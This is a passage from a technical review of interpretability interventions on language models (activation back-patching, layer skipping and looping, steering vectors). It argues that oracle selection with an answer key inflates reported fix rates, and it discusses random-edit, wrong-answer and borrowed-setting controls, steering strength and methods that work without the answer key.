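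This makes the override explanation quite plausible for many of the patches in the study by Mehrafarin and colleagues. It would also explain why the best patches come from the start of the written solution, where the model has computed little, and why tokens for verbs and people work better than those for numbers. It is less convincing for correct answers given without written working. Those answers were right 15.3% of the time with patches from the last quarter of the solution, compared with about 9% with patches from earlier quarters. Late states may well contain the result, since the model has usually computed it by then. They may also contain a wrong result, so copying it would not show that the model had computed a better answer than the one it wrote.

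The written solution was wrong for 211 problems, and at least one patch gave the right answer for 205 of them. These 205 are harder to explain by either route, because the patched run did better than the solution the state came from. But it had a couple of thousand attempts, and a model that reasons afresh that many times will sometimes avoid its original mistake.

### What the random-vector control measured

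Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether the content of the patched state matters, using 100 random problems and the roughly 65,000 patches that had worked on them in LLaMA 3.1 8B. They replaced each patched state with a vector of the same length that pointed partly or wholly in a random direction. At a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original state, 82.5% of the patches still gave the right answer. The share fell to 67.0% at 0.5, 33.3% at 0.25, and 20.7% when the direction was completely random.

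The authors infer that generic disturbance accounts for about a fifth of the effect and the content of the state for the rest. That inference is reasonable for individual patches. However, the 99.5% is a rate per problem, and the authors did not report the comparable figure for the control, which is how many of the 100 problems at least one random vector solved.

That number could be high. The 65,000 patches come to 650 per problem, so random vectors succeeded about 135 times per problem on average. If these successes were independent and equally likely on every problem, twenty attempts would already solve 99% of problems. At the other extreme, if each problem had exactly 650 patches and the successes fell on as few problems as possible, random vectors would solve only 21 of the 100. (The minimum is lower if a few problems supplied most of the patches.)

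The authors left out patches that had originally failed, reasoning that noise might turn some of them into successes by chance and inflate the result. A comparison with the 99.5% should include those chance successes, since the search over real states counts every success, whatever its cause. Leaving them out can only lower the number of problems that random vectors solve. However, 20.7% probably overstates how often a random vector works on a typical problem, because problems with many working patches, presumably the easier ones, make up most of the 65,000. A full search with random vectors, over the same layers and with the same number of attempts per problem, would settle how they compare with real states.

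It is not obvious how a random vector can lead to the right answer to a word problem. It may erase whatever makes the model answer immediately while leaving the rest of the prompt readable, so that the model starts to work through the problem. Knowing which types of output followed random vectors would help test this, but the paper gives them only for real states.

### What the curve and the success density add

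LLaMA 3.1 8B has the same oracle rate, 84%, on logical deduction and geometric shapes, but a random patch works 11% of the time on one and 4% on the other. Plotting the fix rate against k, the number of settings tried, shows this difference because the curve starts at the random-setting rate and ends at the oracle rate. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* recommends reporting the whole curve for sampled answers because the two ends can move in opposite directions when a model changes. The ends could also move in opposite directions between two kinds of edit, if one often works on easy questions and the other rarely works but can fix more questions.

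The end of the curve also shows whether the grid was large enough for the oracle rate to level off. On average, the last setting raises the rate by the share of examples with exactly one working setting, divided by K. In the toy table, two of the four questions have exactly one working setting, so the last setting adds 50% / 3, or about 17 points, raising the rate from 58% to 75%. If many examples in a study have only one working setting, a slightly coarser grid would probably have given a noticeably lower rate. It is harder to say how much a finer grid would add. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per problem do not determine the curve beyond n, even with unlimited problems. New layers or strengths may also behave differently from those already tried.

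The curve is an average, and the success densities behind it show how individual examples differ. In the GSM8K study, at least one patch worked for 97% of the problems whose written solution was wrong and for all of those whose solution was right, but the densities of the two groups differed far more clearly. The median density for wrong solutions was 8.1%, and in about 82% of pairs of one right and one wrong solution, the right one had the higher density. This supports the study's interpretation that useful states are more common in successful reasoning, which would have been hard to show with the oracle rate alone.

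Neither the oracle rate nor the densities show whether the same settings work on every question. If every question has a density of 25%, the best single setting might fix every question or only a quarter of them. Distinguishing these cases requires the success rate of each setting, or a curve that starts from the best one.

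## How many of the fixes could be lucky guesses?

An edit can produce the right answer without repairing anything, and a study that checks every output against the answer key counts this as a fix. How often this happens depends mainly on the number of possible answers. When a question has two options and the model has picked the wrong one, any edit that changes its answer to the other option makes it correct.

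### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose each setting replaces the model's answer with a random draw from m options. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 1/m, so the earlier formula for independent attempts gives an expected fix rate of

1 − (1 − 1/m)^k.

With four options and ten tries, this is 1 − (3/4)^10, or 94%.

| Settings tried | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options | 1,000 possible answers |
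|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97% | 76% | 41% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 94% | 65% | 1% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 5% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18% |

Many real edits leave the answer unchanged, which makes the fix rate lower than random draws would give. Others push the model towards the same option whatever the question, and these can cover the options faster than random draws would. For example, four settings that always produce A, B, C and D will fix every error on four-option questions. If the grid produces d of the m − 1 options that the model did not choose at first, and the edits don't favour the right one, the expected fix rate is d / (m − 1). A grid that produces two of the three remaining options would therefore fix two thirds of the errors by luck.

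Oracle selection takes information from the answer key, which we can measure in bits. Identifying one of four equally likely options takes two bits. A 32-layer model has 496 possible back-patches, so choosing one of them can convey up to log₂ 496, or about nine bits. The choice alone can therefore convey the whole answer, provided that different back-patches lead to different answers.

Lucky guesses can explain fewer of the fixes when there are more possible answers. If the correct answer is one of 1,000 equally likely numbers, trying 200 settings produces at most 200 different answers, so edits that use no information about the question could be right at most 20% of the time.

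### The chain-of-layers study

Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, searched for a separate sequence of layers for each question. The search starts from the model's normal order, and each step skips a block of up to four layers or repeats such a block up to four times. The reward is 1 if the model answers the question correctly using the new sequence, optionally reduced for long sequences.

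This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more attempts on branches that have done well. It chooses the sequence to build on next by the score

Q/v + c√(ln V / v) − λ · length/N,

where Q is the total reward a sequence has earned, v the number of visits to it, V the number of simulations so far and N the number of layers in the model. The first term favours sequences that have led to correct answers, the second those that the search has rarely tried, and the third short ones. One choice in ten is random. Each question gets 200 simulations.

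On a question the model gets wrong, no sequence earns a reward for correctness until the search finds its first right answer. Until then, the answer key can't guide the search, which proceeds by trial and error with a preference for short sequences. The fix rate depends only on how often the search finds a right answer within its budget.

Li and colleagues tested six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 3 with 3 billion parameters, LLaMA 3 with 8 billion, and OLMoE. OLMoE uses only some of its weights for each token. They drew 500 questions from each of seven sets. Two of the sets, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, contain school science questions, nearly all with four options. The other five are the difficulty levels of DART-Math, whose questions have open-ended answers. The table gives accuracy before and after the search for both ARC sets and three of the DART-Math levels.

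| Model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | DART-1 (easiest) | DART-3 | DART-5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B base | 27.8 → 95.8% | 20.8 → 98.2% | 7.0 → 63.6% | 3.0 → 34.8% | 1.4 → 25.6% |
| LLaMA 3B instruct | 39.8 → 95.8% | 37.4 → 98.2% | 13.0 → 81.0% | 5.8 → 47.6% | 14.4 → 44.0% |
| LLaMA 8B base | 45.6 → 95.8% | 42.6 → 98.2% | 13.4 → 79.8% | 4.2 → 42.8% | 0.8 → 29.2% |
| LLaMA 8B instruct | 76.0 → 95.8% | 69.0 → 98.2% | 10.0 → 84.2% | 6.8 → 54.6% | 12.4 → 47.8% |
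| OLMoE base | 24.8 → 95.8% | 21.4 → 97.4% | 12.6 → 57.6% | 3.0 → 32.6% | 1.8 → 16.8% |
| OLMoE instruct | 53.2 → 95.8% | 41.6 → 98.0% | 14.8 → 63.8% | 3.0 → 36.8% | 0.6 → 22.0% |

On ARC-Easy, all six models reach the same score, 95.8% (479 of 500 questions). Two of the base models start at 24.8% and 27.8%, about what guessing would give, while the larger instruction-tuned LLaMA starts at 76.0%. Every model ends up scoring higher on ARC-Challenge than on ARC-Easy, although the ARC-Challenge questions are harder.

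The ARC scores suggest that, after the search, a model's score mostly reflects the answer format and the number of attempts. If the scores reflected each model's knowledge, a model that starts at chance should not finish level with one that starts at 76%. This is an inference from the table. The authors instead take their results as evidence that a model's layers can be recombined into a better model for each question.

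Guessing does not explain the 21 questions that remain unsolved, since 200 random guesses per question among four options would solve practically all of them. If all six models were tested on the same 500 questions, the same 21 may have been impossible for every model, for example because the scoring script could not match their answer keys.

The models did differ when the search could only skip layers. Their scores on ARC-Easy then ranged from 75.4% for the smaller LLaMA base model to 92.8% for the larger instruction-tuned one. Five independent guesses would include the right answer about 76% of the time, so for the smaller base model the search did no better than guessing five times.

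Some of the fixes on ARC may still be real. A base model can encode a fact and still fail to name the matching option, particularly when the prompt has no examples, and an edit might correct that failure. The ARC scores don't distinguish these fixes from lucky guesses.

### Moving the right answer to another letter

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, found a way to tell lucky guesses from real fixes. They rebuilt the layer search and ran it with Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions with up to ten options, taking the highest-scoring option letter as the model's answer. For 99.2% of the questions, at least one altered sequence of layers gave the right answer. They then shuffled the options and ran the same sequences again. If a sequence had helped the model work out the answer, it should still give the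 right answer when that answer moves from C to F.

Most of the repairs failed after shuffling. On 6,866 questions that the unedited model had got wrong and the search had fixed, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 17.7%. (It started below 100% because small numerical differences between runs changed some answers.) Shuffling barely changed the unedited model's overall accuracy (42.2% to 41.9%), but it turned 21.3% of that model's wrong answers into right ones, so on the shuffled questions the repairs did slightly worse than no repair.

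Some of the edits just make the model favour one letter. Qwen3-8B answered C on 76% of 2,800 test questions when layers 20 to 23 were skipped, and A on 74% when layers 28 to 31 were skipped. The unedited model's answer and four constant answers (always A, B, C or D) would together include the right letter on 62.8% of these questions, slightly more than the 62.5% for five sequences proposed by a trained predictor.

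These results come from one model and a benchmark other than ARC. But a search is less likely to hit the right answer by luck among ten options than among four, so the results make the inference about ARC considerably more plausible.

### Open-ended mathematics

The DART-Math results look more like a measure of ability. Accuracy after the search generally falls as the questions get harder, and it varies widely between models, from 16.8% to 47.8% on the hardest level. The search fixed 82% of the larger instruction-tuned LLaMA's errors on the easiest level and 40% on the hardest, which blind guessing among thousands of numbers could not do in 200 attempts.

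A model that gets a question wrong has usually narrowed down the answer. If it has effectively narrowed it to 100 equally likely whole numbers, 200 random draws will include the right one 87% of the time. Westerhoff and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each wrong answer was related to the correct one, and found that the search had fixed 64% of the related answers and 41% of the unrelated ones. They suggest that the edits mostly make small adjustments to answers the model has nearly reached. Luck would produce the same pattern, because a disturbance is more likely to turn 24 into 25 than into 7,000. The "related" label was also broad. It covered any answer of the same order of magnitude, and 88% of the wrong answers received it.

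Some errors in this line of work had more to do with the prompt than with mathematics. In a follow-up, *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) repeated the search on DART-Math with four models and called it strictly a diagnostic tool. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 42.3% to 92.4% on the easiest level and from 8.6% to 44.2% on the hardest. The prompt told the model to put its final answer in a box and showed the word "ANSWER" as a placeholder. When Westerhoff and colleagues used this prompt on their own selection of questions, Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder in 44% of its outputs, and Qwen2.5-3B almost never produced a box within the 50-token limit. Adding one worked example ("What is 1+1?") raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 22.1% to 33.7% and Qwen2.5-3B's from 0.1% to 22.6%. With the original prompt, an edit could fix an answer just by getting the model to write a number in the box.

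Formatting explains only part of the improvement. With the worked example in the prompt, the rebuilt search still raised Qwen3-8B's score from 48.6% to 88.5% on the easiest level and from 11.2% to 46.7% on the hardest.

Averaged over six models and five levels, the unedited models solved 28% of the test questions with one greedy answer and 37% with the best of five sampled answers. The best of five altered layer sequences, which the researchers had chosen for their success on other questions, solved 43%. So sampling without any edit produced about nine of the fifteen points gained. The comparison covers only five attempts, and sampling might do relatively better or worse with 200 attempts.

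### The same problem in self-correction

In self-correction, a model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some earlier studies had used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model tried again only if its answer was wrong.

They reproduced the reported gains and then compared them with random guessing on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions with five options each. This baseline also stops when the answer matches the answer key, but each new answer is a random pick from the options not yet tried.

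| CommonsenseQA | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.8% | 82.0% |
| Two rounds of revision, with the key | 89.7% | 85.5% |
| Two rounds of guessing, with the key | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| Two rounds of revision, without the key | 41.8% | 80.0% |

Guessing fixes a quarter of the original errors in each round, because four options remain after the first answer. Accuracy after r rounds is x + (1 − x) · r/4, where x is the initial accuracy. This formula reproduces both figures in the table and gives 100% after four rounds, as the paper also reports. The paper's printed formula for the step after round k, x + (1 − x)/(5 − k), is off by one. It would give 85.5% for GPT-3.5 after two rounds, and the published figures require 4 − k in the denominator. Guessing would fix 50% of the errors in two rounds, while revision fixed 57% of GPT-3.5's errors and 19% of GPT-4's, though the GPT-4 results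 come from a sample of 200 questions.

The gains also disappeared without the answer key on GSM8K, where answers are open-ended. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the key was used to decide when to stop revising, but fell to 74.7% when it was not. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that GSM8K may have no comparable guessing baseline, but using the key also helps there by preventing further revision of right answers.

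Later work has been more favourable to self-correction in general. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compares methods that rely on the model alone, on external feedback or on extra training. It reports that self-correction can improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but that models already trained to reason gain little and that plain step-by-step prompting is competitive. The objection to using labels still stands, because an answer key exists only for questions that someone has already solved, while a calculator or a test suite can also check answers to new ones.

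### Three controls

The first version of the random-guess baseline needed no edits. For interventions on hidden states or layers, three controls can distinguish lucky guesses from real fixes, and each rules out a different explanation.

A random-edit control replaces the real edits with random ones of the same size and gives them the same number of tries on each question. For steering, the control uses random vectors of the same length at the same layers and strengths. For layer sequences, it skips or repeats the same number of layers in random places. The control compares the share of questions with at least one success under each kind of edit. If random edits do as well as the real ones, the fix rate is no evidence that the content of the real edits matters.

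Mehrafarin and colleagues used random vectors on GSM8K but reported success per patch, so this comparison can't be made from their results. Westerhoff and colleagues tested sets of five random layer sequences on MMLU-Pro. A single random sequence gave the right answer 17% of the time, and at least one of five did 45% of the time, close to the 41% expected from five random guesses among ten options. This control uses the same number of sequences as their predictor, but the full search tried many more.

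In a wrong-answer control, researchers choose a wrong answer to each question beforehand, then measure the share of questions for which at least one setting in the same grid outputs that answer. If this share equals the oracle fix rate, the edits produce the chosen wrong answers as often as the right ones, and the fix rate measures only how widely the outputs vary.

The designated answer has to be about as easy to reach as the correct one, or the control will make the edits look too good. On a multiple-choice question, it can be a random wrong option other than the model's first answer. On an arithmetic question, 23 would be a fair choice if the model said 24 and the correct answer is 25. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it could be another musician's wife, such as Linda McCartney, if before the edit the model gives her name about as much probability as Yoko Ono's.

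The wrong-answer control would be particularly useful for back-patching. Biran and colleagues removed questions for which the model's top answer to a shortened prompt was correct, but the correct name could still have been its second or tenth choice. An edit that merely disturbed the top answer might then move the correct name into first place. Li and colleagues ran neither this control nor the other two controls in their 2025 study. The constant letters on MMLU-Pro indicate how the wrong-answer control would probably turn out there, since an edit that produces C on three quarters of the questions does so whether or not C is correct.

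A borrowed-setting control takes the setting that fixed one question and applies it once to another. If borrowed settings work nearly as often as the original ones, the edit is broadly useful and there is little need to choose a setting for each question. If they rarely work, either each question needs its own setting or the original successes were lucky guesses.

In a related test on DART-Math, Westerhoff and colleagues ranked layer sequences by their success on 1,500 questions at each level, then tested the top 100 on 500 other questions. For 71% of the new questions on average, at least one of the 100 sequences gave the correct answer, while the unedited models solved 28%. The useful sequences carry over to new questions as a group, which is evidence against each success being a one-off accident. But reaching 71% requires the answer key to pick among 100 attempts, and for five of the six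 models, no single sequence solved clearly more questions than the unedited model.

When settings borrowed from other questions fail, researchers can test whether the chosen setting made a repair specific to its question or just got lucky by running it on a changed version of that question. They could shuffle the options of a multiple-choice question, or reword an open-ended one without changing its answer. A setting that had repaired the model's reasoning should usually still work after the change.

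## What changes when the strength is also chosen for each example?

Back-patching has no strength to choose, but an experimenter can multiply a steering vector by any number, positive or negative. Trying twenty strengths at each layer of a 32-layer model gives 640 settings instead of 32. The lack of a natural limit on strength is a bigger problem, because on a question with two possible answers, a large enough positive or negative multiplier can usually reverse the model's choice.

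### The strength needed to flip an answer

Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token a score called a logit. On a two-way question, let the margin m be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The model answers correctly when m is positive. Suppose the margin changes linearly with the strength α:

m(α) = m₀ + α·s

The margin is m₀ without steering and changes by s for each unit of strength α. When the model gets a question wrong, m₀ is negative, and the margin reaches zero at α = −m₀/s.

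Suppose two questions both have m₀ = −2, so the model gives the correct answer a probability of 12%. On the first, s = 0.5, so the margin reaches zero at a strength of 4 and any larger strength corrects the answer. On the second, s = −0.05, so adding the vector slightly lowers the margin. Subtracting the vector raises the margin, which reaches zero at a strength of −40.

| Strength | Margin, s = 0.5 | Margin, s = −0.05 |
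|---|---|---|
| −41 | −22.5 | 0.05 |
| 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −2.25 |

No single strength corrects both questions, but oracle selection counts both as fixed. In this model, any nonzero slope guarantees success. A random vector almost never has a slope of exactly zero, so it would also reach a fix rate of 100%.

If a study only tries strengths between −A and A, in small steps, it fixes the questions for which |m₀/s| is below A. The fix rate therefore depends on a limit that the researchers set themselves. For the two questions above, it is 50% with a limit of 10 and 100% with a limit of 50. (A search over layers at one preset strength avoids this problem, because every push has the same size.)

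The strength needed to fix an example is more informative than the fix rate. The ideal vector points in the direction that raises the margin fastest. A random vector of the same length in d dimensions typically changes the margin about 1/√d as fast. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the random vector would need about 64 times the strength, although both vectors would have the same fix rate if the strength were unlimited.

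The linear model has some empirical support. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would make certain statements. They used a formula in which steering shifts the log-odds of an answer (the margin, when there are two answers) in proportion to the steering strength. For strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities. However, the formula assumes that a vector has the same effect on every input.

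### Inputs that move the opposite way

That assumption often fails for individual questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the slope separately for each input. They used 40 datasets of questions with two answers, one of which shows a particular behaviour, such as preferring immediate rewards. They picked one layer for each of two models using a validation set, steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the difference between the two answers' logits. For every behaviour, the slope varied widely across inputs and was negative for some. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs.

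The answer format caused part of the variation, but much of it remained unexplained. Some vectors pushed the model more easily towards "Yes" than "No", or towards "B" than "A", although the data used to make the vectors contained equal numbers of each.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) later found the same pattern in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which tested 36 such datasets on Llama 2 7B. When all inputs in a dataset received the same vector at the same strength, about a third of inputs moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. A vector's overall effect can also be reversed. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes vectors that identify a concept well in a model's hidden states but suppress it when added with a positive strength.

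These findings are a good reason to want a different strength for each input, since any single strength will help some questions and harm others. They also make a freely chosen sign hard to interpret. If a vector is meant to make a model more truthful, but a third of the fixes come from subtracting it, those fixes are evidence against the vector's label. When a question has only two possible answers, using the answer key to choose the sign can amount to choosing the answer, which brings back the guessing problem. Reporting how many fixes used a positive strength would show how much a result depends on choosing the sign freely.

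### Where the linear picture fails

Real margins level off at large strengths instead of continuing to grow in a straight line. Most transformers rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each layer uses it and again before computing the logits. At a very large strength, the added vector makes up nearly all of the rescaled state, so the question has little influence. If the margin levels off below zero in both directions, there may be no strength that corrects the answer. If the experimenter adds the vector after the last layer, however, the margins at the two extremes typically have opposite signs. One extreme then produces "yes" and the other "no" whatever the question, as in the two-setting grid from the first section.

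With more than two possible answers, success is no longer guaranteed even if every logit responds linearly. In the first question from the table above, the model's wrong answer has a logit of 2 that steering doesn't change, and the correct answer has a logit of 0 that rises by 0.5 per unit of strength. Suppose there is also a third answer with a logit of 1 that rises by 1 per unit. At a strength of 4, the correct answer reaches 2 and ties with the original wrong one, but the third answer is already at 5 and rising faster. Negative strengths lower the correct answer further below the original wrong one, so no strength makes the correct answer the top choice.

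Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed this case for a simplified transformer in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. As the strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens related to the target concept peak later than the others, which leaves a useful range of strengths, but where each token peaks depends on the prompt. At very high strengths, the probability concentrates on a few tokens, which may not include the correct answer to a particular question. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) adds that a vector pointing towards tokens unrelated to the target has unpredictable effects.

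Strong steering also damages the text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite an earlier finding that it can reduce performance by about as much as halving the computation used to train the model. Comparing only the logits of two answers can miss this damage, because the correct answer may have the higher logit even if the model would write gibberish.

### RAPTOR and the cost of certain success

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, compute the strength for each layer and prompt directly. They first train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a hidden state whether a concept such as sarcasm is present. The steering vector v is the probe's weight vector ω scaled to length 1. To steer towards the concept, they use

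α = (g* − g(h)) / ‖ω‖,

where g(h) is the probe's logit for the current hidden state and g* is the target logit. This is the earlier formula with g(h) as the starting margin, g* in place of zero and a known slope of ‖ω‖. The target is a probe probability of 0.9999, or a logit of about 9.2. To steer away from the concept, they use a target of 0.0001. If a state has already reached the target, they leave it alone.

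The rule needs no answer key, so it can run on new prompts. But its target is the probe's output, and reaching that target does not mean the model has answered correctly or even changed what it writes. A linear probe's output also never saturates, so some strength always reaches the target. Gao and colleagues accordingly report a success rate of 1.000 in all eight tests, although the strengths varied considerably.

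| Steering direction | Median strength | 90th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True to false statements | 10.5 | 66.5 | 97.5 |
| False to true statements | 6.9 | 59.3 | 81.5 |
| Towards hate speech | 6.8 | 49.0 | 67.5 |
| Away from hate speech | 4.7 | 24.5 | 249.0 |
| Towards sarcasm | 8.8 | 28.0 | 143.0 |
| Away from sarcasm | 6.2 | 30.8 | 211.0 |
| Towards negative sentiment | 3.6 | 21.3 | 184.0 |
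| Towards positive sentiment | 12.4 | 29.3 | 130.0 |

Every row has the same success rate, so only the strengths show which changes were easy and which needed an extreme intervention. When steering away from hate speech, the largest strength was 53 times the median. In all eight tests, the largest strength occurred between layers 22 and 26, so a search that included those layers would succeed there too, but would often need a much larger strength.

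These strengths are raw distances, so comparing them across layers or models needs care. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) divides the size of each push by the typical length of a hidden state at that layer, because this length varies with depth and between models. A push of 249 disrupts a long hidden state less than a short one, so some of the long tail of strengths may reflect longer hidden states in late layers.

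The text also changed much less than the probe's output suggests. Gao and colleagues steered neutral prompts about films and had another language model rate the target sentiment in the results from 1 to 10. Among the 160 cases with valid outputs under every method, the average rating rose from 1.74 without steering to 2.88. In one of the paper's examples, steering towards hate speech produced "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society." Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the probe's target doesn't guarantee good generated text.

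### How *Memory Injections* chose its strength

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) also searched over layers and strengths in *Memory Injections*, an early attempt to correct models' answers to two-step questions. They gave GPT-2 models prompts such as "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of". They took the missing entity, "The Great Barrier Reef", from a one-step version of the prompt, converted its tokens into a vector, multiplied the vector by a strength and added it at one layer.

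Sakarvadia and colleagues tried every layer with strengths from 1 to 15. They picked the best combination for each model and dataset, not for each prompt.

| Model and dataset | Combinations | Best layer and strength | Average probability of the answer before | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small, 106 handwritten prompts | 180 | 7 and 3 | 8.7% | 45% |
| GPT2-Small, 1,000 generated prompts | 180 | 6 and 5 | 0.086% | 424% |
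| GPT2-Large, 106 handwritten prompts | 540 | 14 and 10 | 15.7% | 68% |
| GPT2-Large, 1,000 generated prompts | 540 | 8 and 9 | 0.2% | 204% |

The headline figure of 424% is the average relative increase in the probability of the correct next token, not the share of answers corrected. It comes from the row with the lowest starting probability. A prompt that started at that row's average of 0.086% and gained 424% would end at 0.45%, so the model would very likely still give a different answer. The handwritten prompts had higher starting probabilities and much smaller relative gains.

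Sakarvadia and colleagues excluded prompts more than two standard deviations from the mean when calculating each average. A probability cannot fall by more than 100% but can rise many times over, so the exclusion probably removed mostly large gains and lowered the reported figure. However, they chose and scored each combination on the same prompts, which somewhat inflates the figure, as it does the rate for a best fixed setting.

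Their control experiments were better than those in some later studies. At the combination of layer and strength that gave the 424% gain, injecting common but unrelated words changed the probability by between −17.1% and 1.6% on average, depending on the type of word. They then searched all layers and strengths with random words, and no type of word matched the best result with the right entity. The content of the injected vector therefore mattered, although the gain could have occurred with few answers becoming correct.

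### Choosing the strength on validation data

Raj fixed the layer and strength before testing them on new questions. The study covers four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, each steered in both directions. For each model and behaviour, Raj used validation questions to choose a layer, then chose the strength between −2 and 2 that changed the behaviour most without exceeding a set loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks.

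Across 109 settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the test questions. This agreement suggests that selection inflated the effect very little. These results measure behaviours, not whether wrong answers became correct, but the same procedure would work for a fix rate.

The side effects were less predictable. Raj counted a setting as surviving if it still changed the behaviour and lost no more accuracy than allowed on new benchmark questions.

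| Permitted loss of accuracy | Settings tested | Settings that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the strictest limit, the best choice in 32 of 56 cases was not to steer. Of the 24 remaining settings, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, so nearly all the failures came from lost accuracy. Some of these failures may be due to small samples, since a setting failed unless its confidence interval excluded a loss above the limit.

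Settings chosen under the 3-point limit also worsened performance in ways that the three benchmarks did not measure. Accuracy on a sample of 64 GSM8K problems fell by 10.2 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, especially at higher relative strengths. When Raj let the models write freely, Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to finish its response within 4,096 tokens, which comparing two answer logits could not have detected.

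## How much of the gain survives when the answer is not available?

An oracle, which checks answers against the answer key, can always keep a correct answer. A method without the key can't tell which answers are already correct, so it will edit some of them and break a few. The share of the oracle's gain that such methods keep varies widely between tasks. On yes-or-no questions about personality traits, one predictor kept 93% of the gain. On mathematics problems, another predictor gained about two percentage points, compared with forty for a search that used the answer key.

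### Weighing fixes against breaks

Let A be the share of questions that the model answers correctly before any edit. An intervention fixes some of the wrong answers and breaks some of the right ones, so accuracy changes by

net change = (1 − A) × fix rate − A × break rate.

Suppose A, the accuracy without the intervention, is 70%. An oracle with a fix rate of 40% breaks nothing, so it gains 0.3 × 40% = 12 points. A fixed setting with a fix rate of 10% and a break rate of 6% gains 0.3 × 10% = 3 points on the wrong answers and loses 0.7 × 6% = 4.2 points on the right ones, so accuracy falls by 1.2 points.

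An intervention raises accuracy only if its fix rate is more than A/(1 − A) times its break rate, where A is the model's accuracy without the intervention. This factor is 1 for a model that is right half the time, 2.3 at 70% and 9 at 90%, so the same edit can help a weak model and harm a strong one. The medical intervention in the first section fixed too few answers, even though the model was initially wrong on most cases. With a break rate of 53%, it needed a fix rate above 29%, but its fix rate was 20%.

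A deployable method can limit the damage by editing only answers that it has some reason to doubt. Suppose that in the 70% example, the model has low confidence on 30% of the questions and is right on only half of these. With the same fix and break rates, editing just this group raises accuracy within it by 0.5 × 10% − 0.5 × 6% = 2 points. That is a gain of 0.6 points over all questions, compared with a loss of 1.2 points from editing every answer.

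### An oracle, two fixed sets and a predictor

*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) compares all of these approaches on the same questions. Each question asks a model whether it agrees with a statement related to one of six traits, such as conscientiousness, Christian belief or a desire to create allies. The "correct" answer is the one the researchers want to elicit because it shows the trait, whether or not it is true. For conscientiousness, that is "Yes" to "It is important to be organized and tidy" and "No" to "I am flighty and irresponsible".

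They steered two models with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers each, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the multilingual Aya-Expanse-8B. For each trait, they computed a steering vector at every layer from 700 examples, trained the predictor on 200 more and tested on another 100. They set the strengths in advance. In the main comparison, they steered three layers at once, which gives C(32, 3) = 4,960 possible sets of layers.

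The oracle tries every triple of layers on each question and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the target answer. The study also includes two methods that choose one triple for all questions about a trait. One, a published rule called LayerNavigator, ranks layers using only the examples used to build the steering vectors. The other picks the three layers with the largest average effect on the test questions, so it uses the answer key, but not separately for each question.

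The predictor's only input is the question. An embedding model turns the text into a vector, which Nelwan and Wicaksono compress to 25 numbers. A small neural network then scores each layer, and the three highest-scoring layers receive their steering vectors. To train the network, they steered each layer alone on the 200 training questions and recorded how much this raised the probability of the target answer.

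The table shows the average rise in that probability across the six traits, in percentage points. It excludes questions where the model already gave the target answer a probability of at least 99%.

| How the three layers are chosen | Uses the test answers | Llama-3-8B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, separately for each question | Yes | 32.5 | 21.7 |
| Predictor, separately for each question | No | 30.3 | 15.1 |
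| Fixed set with the largest average effect | Yes | 24.1 | 14.6 |
| Fixed set from LayerNavigator | No | 20.1 | 0.6 |

Averaged across traits, the predictor's share of the oracle's gain is 93% for Llama and 65% for Aya. For Aya, the predictor did barely better than a fixed set, though that set was chosen using the test answers. The Aya averages are also uncertain, because 80% of its test questions were already at 99% or above, leaving 8 to 32 questions per trait.

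LayerNavigator's set beats the fixed set with the largest average effect on three of the six traits for Llama, even though Nelwan and Wicaksono treat the latter as the limit of what any fixed set can do. Ranking layers by their separate effects doesn't guarantee the best combination of three. The best fixed triple would therefore score higher than 24.1, and the advantage of choosing layers for each question is smaller than the table suggests.

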